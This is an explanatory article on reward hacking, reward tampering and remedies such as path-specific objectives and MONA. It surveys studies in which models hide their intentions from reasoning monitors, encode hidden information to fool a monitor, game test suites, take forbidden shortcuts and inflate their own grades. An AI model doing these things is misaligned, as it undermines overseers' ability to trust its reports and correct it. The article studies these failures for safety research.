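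When an agent tampers with the reward function's inputs, the function stays intact but receives false information. In one hypothetical case, a self-driving car finds a bug in its satellite navigation, appears to be at its destination and stops driving. In the grid version, the agent can attach pictures of diamonds to its own camera and then go to the goal area, where the reward function counts the pictures. An agent also changes its observations whenever it turns its head, so tampering is defined as changing the relation between the observations and the task beyond its intended range. If the agent sees through the same camera as the reward function, the fake pictures also hide things it needs to know, which limits its incentive to tamper. That limit disappears when the reward function has its own camera.

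Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that a sufficiently advanced learner may arrive at tampering by trying to work out its goal. When people send a large reward to indicate that something in the world is satisfactory, the agent has to infer what pleased them. One hypothesis is that it was the state of the world, and another is that it was the sending of the reward. No observation can refute the second hypothesis, because the reward arrives in every case that supports the first. Their agent is a formal idealisation, so the argument does not show when a real system would reason this way.

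The terms vary between authors. Everitt and colleagues don't count gaming a misdescribed reward as tampering, while *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) notes that some frameworks put both under reward hacking. Dharna and colleagues use only two categories, a flawed reward signal and an environment with too few constraints, because these need different repairs. They call the boundary between the two fuzzy. For example, with stored answers, developers could change the reward by testing with fresh inputs each time, or change the environment by hiding the test files from the agent. The diagram shows that either repair would cut the path through S, but it doesn't settle which is better.

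### When the judge is a person

Designers who cannot write a reward function often train a system on people's ratings instead, which adds a person to the route. In *Reward hacking from a causal perspective*, Ward, Everitt and others give the example of a summary that sounds credible and gets a good rating despite missing the key points.

The working group's diagram has a path from the system's behaviour to the person's preferences and from there to the feedback. The person has to see the behaviour to rate it, and what the person is like affects the rating, so the graphical criterion for an instrumental control incentive holds whenever people do the rating. For example, a recommendation system might make its users more emotional if emotional users click "like" more often. The incentive alone does not show that anything bad will happen. A system that writes a better summary also gets its reward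 by changing what the person thinks, so the diagram needs a separate arrow for the summary's quality to distinguish informing people from misleading them.

One proposed remedy is scalable oversight, in which a helper, usually another AI system, advises the person on what feedback to give. It might point out an error in the summary or warn of attempted manipulation. But the path from behaviour through the person to the feedback remains, and the helper adds another, because it observes the behaviour and its comments affect the person's feedback. The diagram therefore still admits an incentive to influence the person, and now also one to deceive the helper. The working group adds that the helper and the system might collude to manipulate the person if their goals made that worthwhile for both.

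The helper can still be useful, because the criterion ignores how strong an incentive is. Suppose a person rewards the coding agent for its passes, but gives nothing for stored answers, which a helper spots with probability p. If repairing the program subtracts 5 from the agent's return and hard-coding subtracts 1, patch B returns 8(1 − p) − 1 on average and patch A returns 3. If the helper catches more than half of the cheats, the agent does better to repair the program, although every arrow remains. But if the agent can disguise the stored answers from the helper by giving up 1 more, cheating returns 8 − 2 = 6 and is worthwhile again. This is the incentive to deceive the helper, and whether it matters depends on how much a disguise subtracts from the return.

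The working group finds the same structure when the advice comes from interpretability tools, which are meant to show what a neural network is computing. A person could use them to lower the reward for a network whose internal activity suggests a plan to deceive. The path through the person remains, and the agent may also have an incentive to fool the tool if we treat the network's internals as something the agent chooses.

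To decide whether a network's internals count as its decision, the working group asks what would change if developers retrained the system with different feedback. Retraining would change the weights, the numbers that determine the network's internal activity, but not how that activity produces behaviour. On this test the internals are the decision and the behaviour is its effect, so training on the tool's advice can favour networks whose internals look harmless when examined with the tool. Something similar may already happen with written reasoning. Summerfield and colleagues cite a study in which developers monitored models' reasoning to prevent hacks, and the models apparently learned to leave their intentions out of it.

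## Training an agent to ignore a chosen route

Path-specific objectives, which Farquhar and colleagues introduced in 2022, exclude a chosen route from the quantity that training maximises, whereas giving the judge better advice leaves every route to the reward open. The agent can still influence the variable on the excluded route, but it no longer gains by doing so.

### Delicate state

A recommendation system can get more clicks by making its users' tastes more predictable. To prevent this with a penalty, a designer would have to specify which tastes users should have. Farquhar and colleagues prefer to remove the system's incentive to control tastes.

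"Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives" defines delicate state as any part of the environment that is both subtle, meaning it is hard to specify a reward for, and manipulable, meaning deliberate influence on it can easily do harm. State can be subtle for several reasons. There may be no defensible ranking of its values, as with people's political views, or the designers may not trust themselves to describe the ranking. A reward may be unenforceable because the state is the reward function itself, and an altered function might not punish the alteration. The law may forbid a reward, since deliberately moving an asset's price can count as market manipulation. Designers may also leave the reward out on purpose, much as a judge applies the law and ignores the political consequences.

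Removing the incentive makes an agent safe only if the delicate state is also stable, meaning that unintended side effects are unlikely to be bad. Farquhar and colleagues compare this to a puzzle box, which comes apart when pressed in the right spots but survives being fumbled with or even used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable too, because most people can think for themselves and are influenced in many different directions.

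### Computing the objective

Let Z be the delicate state. Ordinary training maximises E[R(d, Z(d))], the average reward when Z responds to the agent's decision d. A path-specific objective replaces this with

E[R(d, Z(d0))],

the average reward when everything except Z responds to d, and Z evolves as it would under the baseline d0. The procedure has four steps:

1. Draw the causal diagram and mark Z.
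2. Choose d0, together with a policy for the agent's later decisions, and work out how Z would evolve.
3. For each possible decision, compute the reward with those values of Z filled in.
4. Train the agent to maximise that reward.

When the agent acts many times, the calculation cuts the arrows into the delicate state Z from the agent's decisions. It also cuts those from the rest of the environment, because the agent could otherwise influence Z indirectly through them. The arrows out of Z stay, so the agent can still react to it. No directed path then leads from the agent's decisions to Z, so the agent has no instrumental control incentive on Z.

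Apart from the constant E[R(d0)], this objective is the direct effect from earlier, with Z in place of the target. When the target was held fixed, a large direct effect was a sign of gaming because the designer wanted the reward to come through the target. Here Z is held fixed, and the agent should leave Z alone, so the designer wants the agent to maximise the direct effect.

Suppose the coding agent's developers mark the stored answers S as delicate, with no stored answers as the baseline. The reward in the calculation is then the number of behaviours the program actually performs. Each patch gets the payoff it would have if a maintainer deleted its stored answers before the tests ran, so at the original costs the agent again repairs the program.

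The method also works for the boat race, where no reward depended on finishing, and we don't have to decide whether the target is laps or net progress. If we hold at zero the extra arrow-cell entries that come from doubling back, the boat that steps on and off one cell scores −50 instead of 25, and the boat that sails throughout keeps its 25.

### Choosing how the delicate state evolves

Farquhar and colleagues suggest three kinds of baseline. They consider the policy baseline the most principled and treat the other two as heuristics for when it can't be obtained.

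| Baseline | How Z evolves in the calculation | What the designer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | As it would if a trustworthy policy were acting | A good simulation of the whole system |
| State | By a rule based on the state just before | Knowledge of how Z tends to change by itself |
| Fixed value | It stays as it was | A record of Z, and little change expected in it |

Training with the values Z actually takes would be ordinary reinforcement learning. The designer must instead fill in values that don't depend on anything downstream of the agent's decision, because otherwise the decision could act through the route again. These values can be poor estimates of Z and still remove the incentive, so recanting witnesses are less of an obstacle here.

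### The person on the path

In the smallest experiment, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route gives a reward of 1 and the short route gives 10, but a person is standing on the short route, and trying to walk through them has no effect. The agent can also push the person into the river, which gives no reward in itself but clears the short route. The person's position is the delicate state, and the baseline is fixed at their current position.

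| Agent | What it does | Average reward | Average reward if barging costs 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Barges, then takes the short way | 10 | −1 |
| Path-specific | Takes the long way | 1 | 1 |
| Path-specific, with 10% random actions | Takes the long way unless an accident opens the short one | 1.43 | 0.9 |

Designers could add the penalty in this example, but the example represents cases where they can't write one. In those cases, they would not have the measure used in the last column.

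While the person is on the path, the calculation gives the short route a reward of 0 whatever the agent does to the person, so the long route is better. If the person ends up in the river for some other reason, the calculation starts from there and the agent takes the short route. The version with random actions earns more than 1 on average because it sometimes pushes the person in by accident and then collects the 10. The two averages differ by 0.53 and each push carries a penalty of 11, so it pushed the person into the river in roughly one run out of twenty.

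Farquhar and colleagues present this adaptability as a strength, since an agent that never took the shorter route would score lower even with the penalty included. But the path-specific objective doesn't discourage the accident, because barging is only a wasted move in its calculation.

### Drift in users' tastes

The other experiment uses a simulation of content recommendation that Krueger, Maharaj and Leike built in 2020. It has ten types of user and ten types of article. A population of small neural networks recommends the articles, and each network earns a reward of 1 per click. Users who click come back more often, and users become more interested in the topics they see. Every ten steps, copies of the best-scoring networks replace the worst. This favours networks that have made their users more predictable.

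Farquhar and colleagues treated users' tastes as delicate, but not their loyalty, because they considered it fine to win users back with good service. They changed only the score that determines which networks survive, computing it as if tastes had followed one of three baselines. The policy baseline simulated the tastes that users would have developed from random recommendations. The state baseline slightly strengthened each user's preference for their favourite topic at every step, and the fixed baseline kept tastes as they were at the start.

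Over 2,000 training steps, repeated with 100 random seeds, all three baselines slowed the drift in tastes, and the policy baseline did slightly better than the others. Accuracy barely fell, loyalty changed at about the same rate as before, and training took less than 15% longer. The paper plots the drift as curves but gives no figure for how much remained. Much of the drift had nothing to do with incentives, because even completely random recommendations changed tastes. An accurate recommender also shows people the same topics more often, which speeds up the drift whether or not the recommender gains from it.

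Krueger and colleagues' own remedy was to keep moving the networks between groups of users, so that no network would benefit from the tastes it had shaped. At first this slowed the networks' learning, and therefore the drift in users' tastes. Later it made the networks more accurate, and tastes drifted further than before.

### Losing honest influence as well

Cutting a route removes the incentive for every kind of influence along it. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023) showed this with two small games in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*. In one, a player is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. It earns 2 points if its opponent does not attack, and 1 point for defending when strong or retreating when weak. The opponent sees the move but not the type, and attacks only after a retreat. The best policy is always to defend, which averages 2.9 points but deceives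 the opponent whenever the player is weak. The honest policy, defending only when strong, averages 2.8. When Sahbane and colleagues removed the arrow from the player's move to the opponent's decision, the player's move affected only the point for matching its type, and the player learned the honest policy.

In the other game, a player who knows a number sends a message to a second player, who bets on it. The sender earns something only through the bet, and occasionally earns more if the bet is wrong in a particular way. Removing the route through the bet left the sender with no way to earn anything, so it learned nothing. Sahbane and colleagues also tried a method called shielding, which checks each new policy for deception and keeps it only if it passes. Shielding found the best honest policy in both games, but it needs a safe policy to start from, and their version checks every possible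 situation, which may be intractable in larger problems.

### Protecting the reward process

Several proposals against reward tampering are path-specific objectives with the reward process as the delicate state. In decoupled approval, which Uesato and colleagues proposed in 2020, the agent takes one action and gets feedback on another. This amounts to a policy baseline that uses a separate sample from the agent's own policy. A counterfactual reward function also uses a policy baseline, because it is the function that would have resulted if a safe policy had been acting. An agent that optimises its current reward function judges future states by the function it has now, which is a fixed value.

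Everitt and colleagues worked out how these designs behave on their grid of rocks and diamonds, where the reward function wrongly favours rocks until the agent passes the user.

| Design | Reward function used for planning | Behaviour on the grid | Remaining incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current reward function, allowing for later changes | Today's, although later actions will follow later functions | Avoids the user and gathers rocks | To preserve today's function |
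| Current reward function, ignoring later changes | Today's, as if it would also govern all later actions | Passes the user and gathers diamonds | None over the reward function |
| Direct learning | The intended one, inferred from what the user does | Goes to the user at once, then gathers diamonds | To learn more about the intended function |
| Counterfactual reward function | The one a safe policy would have led to | Predicts the correction and gathers diamonds | To learn more about that function |

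The agent that allows for later changes avoids the user because a corrected version of itself would stop collecting rocks. The agent that ignores later changes doesn't resist correction, but it also won't protect its reward function from accidents. The incentives to learn more are usually welcome, although Everitt and colleagues warn that an agent could interrogate the user by force. Direct learning depends on the designer's model of how the user's behaviour reflects their wishes, and the agent may ignore a valid correction if that model is wrong. A counterfactual agent may ignore a correction that the user would not have made under the safe policy.

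All of these results need assumptions, including that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. This assumption can fail if others can see the reward function, because an agent might then change the function to convince them that it will cooperate.

False inputs require different designs. In the version of the grid where the agent can stick pictures of diamonds on its camera, a reward function with access to the whole history could give reward only for one correct sequence: a step up, a step to the right, then stop. This proves that a reward function that prevents the trick exists, but programming the sequence directly would be easier. A more practical design computes the reward from the agent's beliefs about the world instead of from the camera image, because an agent that has stuck a picture on its camera can still keep track of where the real diamonds are.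 This design works only if the reward function interprets those beliefs correctly and the agent has no incentive to alter the model that produces them. The agent has no such incentive if it plans as if that model will never change.

None of these designs repairs a misdescribed reward, so none of them would stop a coding agent from storing answers.

### Tests on language models

Nobody seems to have published a test of path-specific objectives on a language model in 2025 or 2026. The closest experiment is in *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), by Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025). They train a model on the reward for each step plus an overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be later, but never on what actually happens later. They use the same graphical criterion to show that the agent has an incentive to control the current state and reward, but not later ones.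 Because the method excludes routes according to when they occur, nobody has to mark a delicate state or choose a baseline.

In one experiment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A grader scored whether the tests were correct but not whether they covered the problem. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, sometimes all with the same expected output. Its code passed these tests but did badly on better, hidden ones. The model trained with MONA scored lower on the visible reward but higher on the hidden tests.

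In another experiment, the model summarized a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decided on the loan from the summary. In the training data, nationality predicted the right answer every time and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. Ordinary training taught the model to hide the nationality from a monitor by encoding it in the tone of the summary. To check this, the researchers changed only the nationality on each application. The model's performance fell sharply, while the performance of the model trained with MONA barely changed.

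The protection disappeared when the approval depended on outcomes. The researchers replaced the overseer's judgement with the result a frozen decision-making model reached from each summary, and the model in training learned to slant its summaries so that the frozen model used nationality in its decisions. The approval was downstream of the agent's action, which the rule for baselines forbids. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduces a gridworld from the same work and examines how far approval can depend on outcomes.

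MONA also does not prevent cheats that fit in one step. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues note that the model in their coding experiment could still write code that recognises the test cases and returns the expected outputs, as patch B does. They argue that such cheats are often easier to detect than multi-step plans.

Other work on language models cuts a route somewhere other than in the agent's objective. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) trains reward models whose scores should not vary with spurious factors such as length, though according to the paper, this invariance can't be learned precisely without counterfactual examples. Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Resist and Update*, intervene after training. They use the answer a model would give in a neutral context as the reference for its answer under pressure, for instance from a confident user, aiming for reports to change with evidence but not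 with pressure or prestige. This method has the same form as a path-specific calculation with the neutral context as the baseline, but it changes the model's reports rather than the training reward.

### What the method leaves open

A path-specific objective requires the designer to name the route that the agent should ignore, but not the target that it should reach. The method can therefore be used where nobody can define a good outcome for users' tastes, but the agent can still use any bypass that the designer did not name. Suppose the coding agent can also loosen the eight failing tests, which subtracts 1 from its payoff, as hard-coding does. If only the stored answers are delicate, loosening the tests gains 7 and repairing the program gains 3, so the agent loosens the tests. Naming the forbidden route may also still require the designer to describe their intent.

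The method also removes only the agent's motive for causing an effect, so the effect can still occur. Suppose again that the agent's repair tool stores test answers automatically, so that patch D subtracts 0.5 from the payoff and patch A subtracts 1. With the stored answers held at zero in the calculation, patch D gains 7.5 and patch A gains 7, so the path-specific agent submits patch D. It gains nothing from the stored answers, but they will still hide next month's faults. Similarly, if a coin worth 0.1 lay beside the path to the ice cream, and reaching for it always knocked the person into the river, the path-specific agent would reach for the coin.

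An impact measure handles these cases better, because it penalises the agent for moving the delicate state away from its baseline, whatever the reason. But Ward and colleagues point out in their post on reward hacking that a recommender with such a penalty has an incentive to stop its users from developing new interests, since these would be a departure from the baseline. A path-specific recommender does not try to change tastes or to keep them the same, but it does nothing to prevent echo chambers, where each recommendation narrows the tastes on which the next one depends. Ward and colleagues suggest combining the path-specific approach with other techniques, and note that adding an impact measure would bring back some of the bad incentives.

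The safety of a path-specific agent depends on stability, which is hard to establish. A single harmful side effect shows that a system is unstable, but Farquhar and colleagues call proving stability an open problem. They expect stability to be a reasonable assumption for a reward function that engineers can isolate, or for political preferences that already withstand competing campaigns. The assumption would fail if the content a user finds most interesting also happened to radicalise him. The recommender would then radicalise him by predicting his interests accurately, with no incentive to change his views.

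## Testing for a bypass when the target cannot be observed

Every calculation so far has used the true value of T, which the coding example supplied. The developers of a real agent see only which tests pass, so someone has to find out how many behaviours the program actually performs. For a chatbot's advice or a long research project, nobody may ever learn the true value.

When the target cannot be observed, experimenters can change the causal diagram. They can add a better measure of the target and keep it out of training, block the intended path so that any reward must have come another way, or disturb the evaluator and check whether the reward persists.

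### Measuring the target separately

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained language models to solve programming-competition problems. The reward was the share of tests passed in an incomplete test suite with three known loopholes that each let a program pass without solving the problem. A complete, held-out suite represented the target. An attempt counted as a hack if it passed at least 80% of the training tests and less than 10% of the held-out ones.

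A 14-billion-parameter model's held-out pass rate peaked at 0.49 after about 100 training steps and then fell to 0.12, while its training pass rate climbed to 0.86. By the end, about 65% of its attempts were hacks. With the same training, hacks made up 48% of attempts by a 7-billion-parameter model and 8% by a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The 7-billion model appears to have been a base model, whereas the 14-billion model had already been trained to follow instructions, so size may not explain the whole difference between them.

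The choice of thresholds also affects how a patch is classified. Patch B in the coding example is a pure cheat, but it leaves the program performing two of its ten behaviours, so it would pass every training test and about 20% of the held-out ones. Beigi and colleagues call such results "narrow-honest". Their cut-off suits programs written from scratch better than patches to a program that already performs some of the required behaviours.

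Having both scores also let them study what happens when developers close a bypass. They copied the model at about step 180, when it was hacking in 40% of attempts, and continued training the copies under different rewards. When they closed two of the three loopholes, the model moved to the remaining one, and after 60 more steps it was using that loophole in 49% to 61% of attempts, depending on which one they had left open. This supports the earlier suspicion that an agent that relies on one bypass will find another when developers close the first.

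Another copy was trained on the complete suite. Its hack rate fell to 6% within 20 steps and then to 3%. After 80 steps, the researchers restored the flawed reward, and within 22 steps its hack rate was back at 25%, which the original model had taken 164 steps to reach. A low hack rate under a good reward is therefore weak evidence of how the same model will behave under a bad one.

Questioning the model about a fixed set of hacked programs gave an earlier warning. The model had to say whether each program solved the task, whether a limited test suite would accept it, and how it could pass while failing the task. Two other language models graded the answers. Some versions of the model hacked in under 5% of attempts but did well on these questions, and 20 steps later they hacked in 37%. Versions that already hacked in 15–30% of attempts but did badly on the questions reached only 25%. The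 researchers tested only one kind of task, with loopholes they knew about, and say the pattern may differ elsewhere.

*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2026) studies a reward that the target cannot influence. "Wireheading" means manipulating the measurement of reward instead of doing the task. Two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, judged film reviews as positive or negative, did single-digit arithmetic and summarised news articles. In one condition, the model also graded its own answer, and that grade was its reward. In another, the model still graded itself, but an outside score supplied the reward. These two conditions differ only in the causal arrow from the grade to the reward. A control group gave no grades.

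On summaries, Llama's reward rose to about 0.95 when it came from the model's own grades, while accuracy stayed at about 0.05, compared with about 0.20 in the control group. The average grade exceeded accuracy by about 0.92 when the grade was the reward and by about 0.55 when it was not. So roughly 0.37 of the 0.92 inflation came through the causal path from grade to reward, and the rest was present even when the grade was not the reward.

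Some of that remainder may come from using a poor separate measure of the target. ROUGE, the accuracy score for summaries, counts how much wording a summary shares with a reference summary, so a good summary in different words scores badly. On arithmetic and film reviews, where the right answer is clear, inflation without the reward link was close to zero or negative.

Africa and Ting also prove a condition under which manipulation is better than honest work. Suppose some manipulating action is available at every step and always yields the maximum reward of 1, while honest work yields at most r < 1 on average. The agent can collect 1 at every later step whether it manipulates or works now, so manipulating now is better by at least 1 − r. If honest work yields at most 0.2, the advantage is at least 0.8, but it approaches zero for a task the agent nearly always gets right.

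Mistral kept an accuracy of 0.75 on arithmetic while inflating its grades. Africa and Ting take this as a sign that capable models may treat honest work and manipulation as additive sources of reward. But in this condition the grade was the only reward, so correct answers earned nothing. A simpler explanation is that the model could already do the arithmetic and nothing in training pushed it to stop answering correctly.

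### Closing the intended route

An experimenter who can't observe whether the target moved can design the task so that it doesn't move. *ImpossibleBench* (October 2025) gives coding agents tests that contradict the stated task. A program that does what the task describes must fail these tests, so any program that passes did something else, and the experimenter needs no held-out measure. One possible innocent explanation for a pass is that the agent reasonably concluded that the tests were right and the description was out of date.

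*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) applies the idea to office and computing work. Each of its seven tasks has an official procedure and a shortcut. In one, a cloud service's budget has run short, and an agent must prevent the service from being slowed down as a result. The official procedure is to scale services down and ask for an extension, and the shortcut is to take credits from another team without approval. Ten models each attempted eight versions of every task three times, for a total of 1,680 runs. Software checked the final state of the environment to determine whether the agent had completed the task and whether it had taken the shortcut.

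The models took shortcuts in 86 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 took none. The versions differ in only one respect, so comparing them shows what affects the rate.

| Change | Compared with | Change in shortcut rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Official procedure cannot succeed | Baseline | +15.7 |
| Rules permit the shortcut | Baseline | +6.2 |
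| Rules about the shortcut are vague | Baseline | +4.8 |
| Prompt describes the task as critical | Baseline | 0.0 |
| Prompt adds an existential threat | Critical task | −0.5 |
| Shortcut is permitted but useless | Permitted and useful | −7.6 |

The models took the forbidden shortcut in 4 of 210 baseline runs when the official procedure was open and in 37 of 210 when it was closed. They completed nearly 99% of the tasks with the procedure open and 12% with it closed. Given the same 500-credit budget shortfall, GLM-5.1 moved the credits from another team, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

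Permission was the same in both versions, so the last row of the table suggests that models take a shortcut partly because of what they gain from it. But the only reward in these tasks is completing them, and Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues do not claim to have shown that any model exploits a reward it learned in training.

Closing a route changes the agent's decision as well as the target. To compute a direct effect, one keeps the agent's decision fixed and sets the target back to its baseline, but in these experiments the agent runs into the obstacle and decides again. The coding agent described earlier loses 0.5 from its payoff for repairing the program and 1 for hard-coding answers, and it submits the honest patch A. If the developers make repairs impossible, hard-coding is worth 7 and doing nothing is worth 0, so the same agent cheats. A test that closes the honest route would flag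 this agent, although nothing was wrong with its ordinary work. The test is useful for measuring what an agent is prepared to do, but it overstates how often the agent games its reward when honest work is possible.

Whether the agent takes a shortcut also depends on what else it can do at the obstacle. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues took the three tasks with the most shortcuts and reran their closed versions on the two Gemini models, which took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. Three separate changes each reduced this to 4 of 18: reminding the models of the policy, stating the boundary in the prompt, and adding an approved way to report the obstacle. The samples are small, but the third change is interesting because it gave the agent an honest option without changing the rules.

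### Disturbing the evaluator

If a chatbot's answer scores well because it uses bullet points, rewriting it as paragraphs should lower the score. Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026), in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, turn this into a general test. They take an answer y and make five versions with a different format but the same content and roughly the same length, and five with different content in the same format. Let Δ_fmt be the average drop in score when the format changes and Δ_cnt the average drop when the content changes. They then compute

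G = Δ_fmt / (Δ_fmt + Δ_cnt + ε),

where ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. They flag the answer when G exceeds a threshold, which they chose using examples that people had labelled.

The four patches show what G measures if we treat removing the stored answers as a change in format and undoing the repairs as a change in content.

| | Passes lost without the stored answers | Passes lost without the repairs | G |
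|---|---|---|---|
| Patch A | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Patch B | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| Patch C | 3 | 5 | 0.375 |
| Patch D | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Δ_fmt gives the correct values for patches A, B and C, including the three bypassed passes out of eight in patch C. It gives patch D the same value as patch A because it measures the direct effect with the target at its new value, and so misses stored answers that duplicate honest repairs.

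Akter and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3 models of 8 and 70 billion parameters on four tasks, with GPT-4 or the larger Llama-3 as the judge, and had people label 1,200 pairs of responses. For summaries judged by GPT-4, 74.2% of the answers the method flagged were gaming according to the human labels (its precision), and it caught 78.6% of the gaming. The abstract gives these as the overall figures, but they are the best results among the eight combinations of task and judge. The lowest precision was 70.1%.

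The method's warnings came a median of three checkpoints before people noticed a decline in quality. Much of this performance comes from a component that tracks how closely the judge's scores agree with human scores, which amounts to measuring the target separately. That component alone had an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.694, compared with 0.734 for the full method, so the disturbances added about 0.04.

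The statistic also has trouble with the cases it is meant to detect. In one example, an answer full of headings and bullet points got 8.2 out of 10 from the judge and 5.1 from people. Its Δ_fmt was 0.31 and its Δ_cnt was −0.12, because the score went up when the content changed. This makes G about 1.6, although it is supposed to lie between 0 and 1. Akter and colleagues prove that a high G implies a minimum gap between the judge's score and the true one, but that minimum is proportional to Δ_cnt, so here it is negative and guarantees nothing. The content changes are also mostly paraphrases that must pass an automatic check for same meaning. A good answer should keep its score when paraphrased, so a small Δ_cnt need not be a bad sign.

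The paper also reports a precision of 78.4% and a recall of 81.7% for simulated games and robots, where the disturbances include changes to the simulation's physics. These figures are hard to interpret. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, an earlier paper by the same researchers (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025), reports the same two numbers on the same 2,156 labelled episodes, but for six detectors that do not use disturbances. One of the six compares the reward with the true objective. Even a real drop in reward under altered physics would be ambiguous, since a robot that walks without gaming the reward under normal gravity may fall over when the gravity changes.

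### Training the reward to ignore the bypass

One can train a reward model to be unaffected by a disturbance instead of using the disturbance to find the model's weak points. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* describes CausalRM, a method for cutting the spurious path from factors such as length and flattery to the reward.

A reward model usually starts from a language model, which turns a question and answer into a long list of numbers, and adds a small layer that converts the list into a score. CausalRM first splits the list into a "causal" part and a "non-causal" part, then computes the score from the causal part alone. A second predictor estimates people's preferences from the non-causal part, and training adjusts the split so that this predictor fails. A third component is trained to rebuild the original list from both parts, which stops the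 model from discarding information.

The experiments use a seven-billion-parameter model for mathematics and another for open-ended dialogue, and the test questions include some similar to the training data and some different from it. According to the paper, CausalRM predicts preferences more accurately than existing reward models, responds less to length and flattery, and produces better chatbots when used as the reward in training.

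Some earlier methods need someone to list the spurious features in advance, for instance by giving length a separate score, while others filter out irrelevant information without a list. CausalRM doesn't need a list either. It sorts features into causal and spurious parts by how well each part predicts people's preferences. If raters tended to prefer longer answers, length helps to predict their choices, so the training objective favours keeping it in the causal part. The objective doesn't distinguish features that make an answer better from features that merely please raters, so someone still has to decide that length is spurious.

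CausalRM also aims for a stricter condition than it needs, which is statistical independence between the reward and the non-causal factors. If good answers to hard questions tend to be longer, a reward that measured quality perfectly would correlate with length and violate this condition. The causal requirement is only that the reward should stay the same when the length changes and the quality does not.

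### How much can depend on the verdict

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, it estimated the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours if runs in which the model cheated count as failures, about 71 hours if they are excluded, and over 270 hours if they count as successes. METR does not regard these figures as robust, but the largest is more than twenty times the smallest, even though the model's behaviour is the same in all three.

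Counting the runs as failures assumes that the model would never have solved those tasks if it had been unable to cheat, and counting them as successes assumes that it always would have. Dropping them assumes that it would have done about as well on those tasks as on the rest, which is doubtful if models cheat more on harder tasks, as most did in the text games with planted cheats. Rerunning the same tasks with the bypass closed would measure this directly, but someone would first have to find the bypass.

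### When nobody can check the target

In the experiments that worked best, the researchers knew more about the target than the process that gave the reward did. Beigi and colleagues had the complete test suite, and anyone using *ImpossibleBench* knows that no honest program can pass. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, consider what happens when a variable is latent, meaning that the developers cannot observe it.

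Their example is an AI weather reporter that receives reports of temperature, rainfall and wind speed and answers questions about the weather. The developers see the same reports, so they can reward it for correct answers about rainfall. They may also want to ask whether the sun was shining, which no instrument recorded. Sunshine affects all three measurements, so the diagram has an arrow from sunshine to each, and a capable agent can make a good guess from the reports. But no arrow runs from sunshine to the reward, because the developers cannot see whether the sun was shining and so cannot reward the agent for being right about it.

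Developers can still reward the answers they judge to be right, and hope that the agent learns to report what it believes. But two different agents would do well under this training: an honest one that gives its own best guess, and one that gives the answer the evaluator would accept, which Friedl and colleagues call an evaluation simulator. To see how they differ, suppose the developers infer sunshine from warm, dry weather, which is always correct in the region where they train the agent. They then use the agent in a desert, where strong winds can fill the sky with dust.

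| Report | Was it sunny? | Developers' judgement | Honest agent | Evaluation simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training: warm, dry, calm | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Training: cool, wet, windy | No | No | No | No |
| Desert: hot, dry, very windy | No | Yes | No | Yes |

The developers would see no difference between the two agents during training. In the desert they would probably prefer the simulator, because it agrees with them.

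The definition of honesty concerns the agent's beliefs. Let o be what the agent observes and Pr_A the probabilities in its own model of the world. An answer y to a question about Y is honest if

Pr_A(Y = y | o) ≥ Pr_A(Y = y′ | o)

for every other possible answer y′. It is truthful if Y really equals y. A football referee who relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time is honest when he repeats their mistake, but he is not truthful.

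A capable agent with enough information will believe the true answer. Friedl and colleagues show that the errors in such an agent's probabilities shrink in proportion to the gap between its performance and the best possible. If its observations determine the answer, then once those errors are small enough it gives the true answer a probability above one half, so its best guess is correct. Rewarding true answers could then teach honesty where the developers can recognise true answers, but the agent may behave differently where they can't.

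The main theorem covers an evaluator that makes no mistakes at all during training but would make some elsewhere. The proof runs as follows:

1. Define two goals. The first gives 1 for the answer that is most likely to be true, given what the agent observes. The second gives 1 for the answer that the evaluator would give.
2. Under every training condition, the evaluator's best guess is right, so the two goals favour exactly the same answers.
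3. Take an agent that pursues the second goal perfectly under all conditions. It also does as well as possible on the first goal throughout training, so a training strategy that is indifferent between fully capable agents may produce it.
4. Under some other condition, the evaluator makes a mistake. The agent repeats the mistake, although its own model of the world gives a different answer, so it is dishonest.

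No such training strategy can therefore guarantee an honest agent, even with perfect feedback, and showing the agent more varied conditions does not necessarily help. A second theorem shows that if the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the agent can predict from what it observes, every agent that does as well as possible in training is dishonest, because it earns the reward by repeating those mistakes instead of telling the truth. If the developers added desert reports but kept judging them in the old way, dishonesty would go from possible to certain. Mistakes that the agent cannot predict are less harmful, and it may still do best by telling the truth.

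The second theorem also assumes that the agent's answer affects nothing except its reward and that the best policy depends on the state of the world. The first of these assumptions holds for someone who reports the weather but not for a coding agent, whose patch changes the program. Both theorems assume that the agent and the developers describe the world with the same variables and that each question refers unambiguously to one of them. Friedl and colleagues note that a system with different concepts might have nothing in its model that corresponds to "sunshine", and then it isn't clear what an honest answer would be.

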